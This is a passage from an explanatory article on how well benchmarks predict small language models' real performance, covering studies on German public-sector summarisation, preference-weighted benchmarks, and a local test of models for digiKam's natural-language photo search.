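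Gevers and Daelemans also fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the results of the sixth. They first used only model size and scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense, then added the common-sense scores. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every model. Adding the common-sense scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for false beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP, a task about physical events in short stories, but R² for sarcasm stayed below zero.

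Noise may explain some of the failures. One task had 31 items, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. But the sarcasm task also failed, and it had about 100 items, as many as TRIP, so the number of items can't explain all of the failures.

Even the successful forecasts only predicted results on other tests. All eight tasks had fixed answer options, and the software scored them by probability, as it did the benchmarks. The 23 models also span such a wide range of sizes that few would fit on a phone.

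Models can rank differently under different conditions of use, even when the questions stay the same. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared models' results through the developer interface with their results in public chatbots. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.52 across nine benchmarks. It ranged from 0.07 for GSM8K, where strong models may score too closely for their order to mean much, to 0.96 for AA-Omniscience. The study did not focus on small models, but apps built around them also add their own instructions and settings.

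### Why size was a poor guide for German public offices

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on work for the German public sector. They had noticed that public offices often choose a model because of media coverage or because its developer is German. One task was to summarise documents such as laws, court decisions and ministry publications. Each model's score is an average over four sets of documents and four automatic measures of quality.

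| Size class | Models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 20 billion parameters) | 22 | 0.646 |
| Medium (20 to 70 billion) | 9 | 0.737 |
| Large (over 70 billion) | 8 | 0.757 |

The medium and large models all did fairly well, while the small ones ranged from joint second place to last. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14.7 billion parameters, scored 0.770 and beat every large model except Mistral Large 3, which scored 0.780. GPT-4o Mini tied with Phi-4 but may not belong in the small class, because OpenAI has not published its size and estimates run from 8 to 28 billion parameters.

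Across all the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the score, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank (0.45²). Differences in training are one likely reason the correlation is not stronger. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), a small Llama 3.1 model with extra training on Estonian scored well above the trend for its size, and gpt-oss-120b scored below it.

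The models in the German test also differed in how much text they could read at once. The researchers cut off the end of any document that was too long for a model. SmolLM 1.7B can read about 2,000 tokens and the slightly smaller Llama 3.2 1B about 128,000, so SmolLM may not have received most of a long law that Llama could read in full. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants summaries of long documents, and it can't be inferred from a model's parameter count.

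The models also differed in compression. Most of the small models ran at 4 bits, but the model list shows no compression for Phi-4. At 16 bits, its parameters alone would take up about 29 GB, more than most laptops can spare. An office would probably need a compressed version to run Phi-4 on a laptop, and that version would have to be tested separately.

These results are a good reason to test small models individually, but they don't show that public benchmarks would have picked the wrong ones, because Dalerci and colleagues compared summary quality with model size rather than with public scores. The quality measures were also automatic, so the study can't show whether civil servants would find the best-scoring summaries the most useful.

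Even a ranking for summarisation can be too general to predict how models will do on a particular kind of document. The models' rankings on Swiss court decisions and German ministry publications had a correlation of only 0.46. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two of the four sets but 27th on the court decisions, so a court that picked it for its overall score of 0.767 could have found its summaries much worse than expected.

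### Weighting questions to match preferences

Benchmarks can agree well with human judgments when they closely match how the models are used. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark results with people's rankings of models in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated with those rankings at over 0.80, while scores on Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average. The Basque benchmarks that agreed best with the rankings were written in Basque rather than translated from English.

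Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to make benchmark scores match preferences more closely without writing new questions. They took 4,364 models' results on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and trained a program to weight each question separately instead of counting them all equally.

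The program compares models in pairs for which it knows the preferred one, and adjusts the weights to make this penalty as small as possible over all the pairs:

penalty = ln(1 + exp(−(score of the preferred model − score of the other model)))

The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred model leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Questions that preferred models tend to get right and others get wrong therefore gain weight.

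To find out whether the weights carry over to larger models, the researchers learned them from models below a certain size and tested them on models above it. The table gives the share of pairs that each method put in the preferred order for helpfulness, where guessing would get 50%:

| Models in the test | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters or more | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.1% |
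| 30 billion or more | 60.5% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| 70 billion or more | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |

With equal weights, the benchmarks barely predicted the preferred order of the largest models. The learned weights did much better, although they came entirely from smaller models. But using only the task that best matched the preferences achieved more than half of that improvement.

The best results required learning the weights from about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Weights learned only from models with less than about 1 billion parameters ranked large models no better than chance. Most of the improvement came from adding results from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Groups of about 20 models could work as well as the full set, but the researchers found those groups by trying many of them and could not find a way to pick a good one in advance.

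The experiment shows that weights from small models can help to rank large ones, but it did not test them on new small models, which are the ones someone choosing a model to run on a phone needs to compare.

The larger problem is that the preferences came from reward models rather than from people. Reward models are programs trained on earlier ratings to predict how highly someone would rate a reply. They scored each model's replies to the prompts in IFEval, the instruction-following test that the researchers had kept out of the five benchmarks. If a reward model favours long replies, for example, the learned weights may pick up the same bias, and the agreement between the two will still look good.

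The results also depended heavily on the reward model. With a different reward model for helpfulness, called GPT2, the learned weights put only 62.0% of pairs of the largest models in the preferred order, about the same as the best single task. Both reward models are supposed to represent what people find helpful, so at least one of them must do so poorly.

Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may miss differences between people's preferences. They also point out that their method needs a reliable ranking to learn from, and anyone who already has one may not need a new benchmark. The method could still save work when new models come out, but only if the weights prove accurate when checked against real users' choices.

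### A local test for photo search

digiKam is a free program for organising photos. Version 9.2, which Paul (2026), in *digiKam 9.2 brings natural language search, Immich plugin*, reported in November, lets people search their collections in ordinary language. A user might type "Landscape photos with red labels", one of the examples in digiKam's *Advanced Search Improvements Using Natural Language Query* (2026), and a small language model on the user's own computer turns the request into search settings.

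Srirupa Datta, who developed a digiKam feature that turns requests for photos into search settings, had been using Qwen2.5-1.5B because it felt right, and then decided to check that choice. *Bigger Wasn't Better* (Datta, 2026) describes a test of three models, including TinyLlama, on about 40 requests for which Datta had written the correct settings by hand. For example, a request for five-star photos from 2023 should produce a date range and a rating. The test used the exact prompt that digiKam sends, without a chat template because digiKam doesn't use one, and recorded memory use and response time as well as accuracy. Datta had expected the bigger model to do better, but it did not. Measuring more than accuracy matters because, as *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found, the models with the best scores need not be the best on speed, memory or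 following the prompt.

Datta's test is good evidence of how these three models handle this prompt in this program, but it can't show which is best in general. The missing chat template may have hurt some models more than others, and Datta had developed the feature with Qwen, so the prompt may suit Qwen best. Rewriting the prompt for each model might change their ranking.

A test of 40 requests can detect only large differences between models. If one model gets 6 requests right that the other gets wrong, and the other gets 2 right that the first gets wrong, the first leads by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. If the models still differed on a fifth of the requests, Datta would need about 77 requests for a 10-point lead to exceed its margin of error. Even a model that got all 40 right could still fail on as many as 7% of similar requests.

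The accuracy figures also leave out the rest of the program. Datta scored the model's output before digiKam's other software had cleaned it up, so a mistake in the test might never reach the user. Other mistakes could come from outside the model. For instance, digiKam first translates requests in other languages into English, and a test in English can't detect a bad translation. In an earlier post, *The Model Was Never the Hard Part*, Datta (2026) found that nearly all the difficult problems came from the software around the model. A developer should therefore test whether the finished search finds the right photos, as well as testing the model.

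### Whether a local test is too narrow

One objection to such tests is that 40 requests from one developer are fewer than the items in a public benchmark and may be just as narrow. The developer may phrase requests in ways other people would not, or leave out the kinds the model handles poorly. A public benchmark at least has outside users who can find its mistakes.

A local test like Datta's only has to support a narrow claim, such as that a certain build turns typical digiKam requests into the right settings often enough, on an ordinary laptop, without a long wait. The 40 requests can be reasonable evidence for that. The objection would be decisive if Datta wanted to show that one model is more capable than another. The same requests would be almost useless as evidence for a public index, which has to support a much broader claim because its readers want models for all sorts of purposes.

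Even closely related uses may need separate tests. Filestash's *Local LLM Hardware Comparison for what will be yet another search plugin* (2026) tests small models for searching files. As in digiKam, the models have to interpret a short request, but they write a query in SQL, a database language, instead of filling in search settings. A model that does well in digiKam could still be bad at writing SQL.

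The reply to the objection works only if the requests resemble those users will make. Developers can make this more likely by collecting requests from several future users and writing down the correct results before they run any model. They should also decide in advance how many mistakes and how much delay they can accept.

Some of the requests should stay unused until the end, like the benchmarks that the Olmo 3 team held back. Otherwise, a developer who keeps changing the prompt until all 40 requests work can't tell how much of the improvement carries over to new requests.

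The final check has to come from people using the program. Because digiKam searches never leave the user's computer, its developers can't simply count how many fail. They would have to ask volunteers to report failed searches, along with some successful ones, and compare the failure rate with the one in Datta's test.
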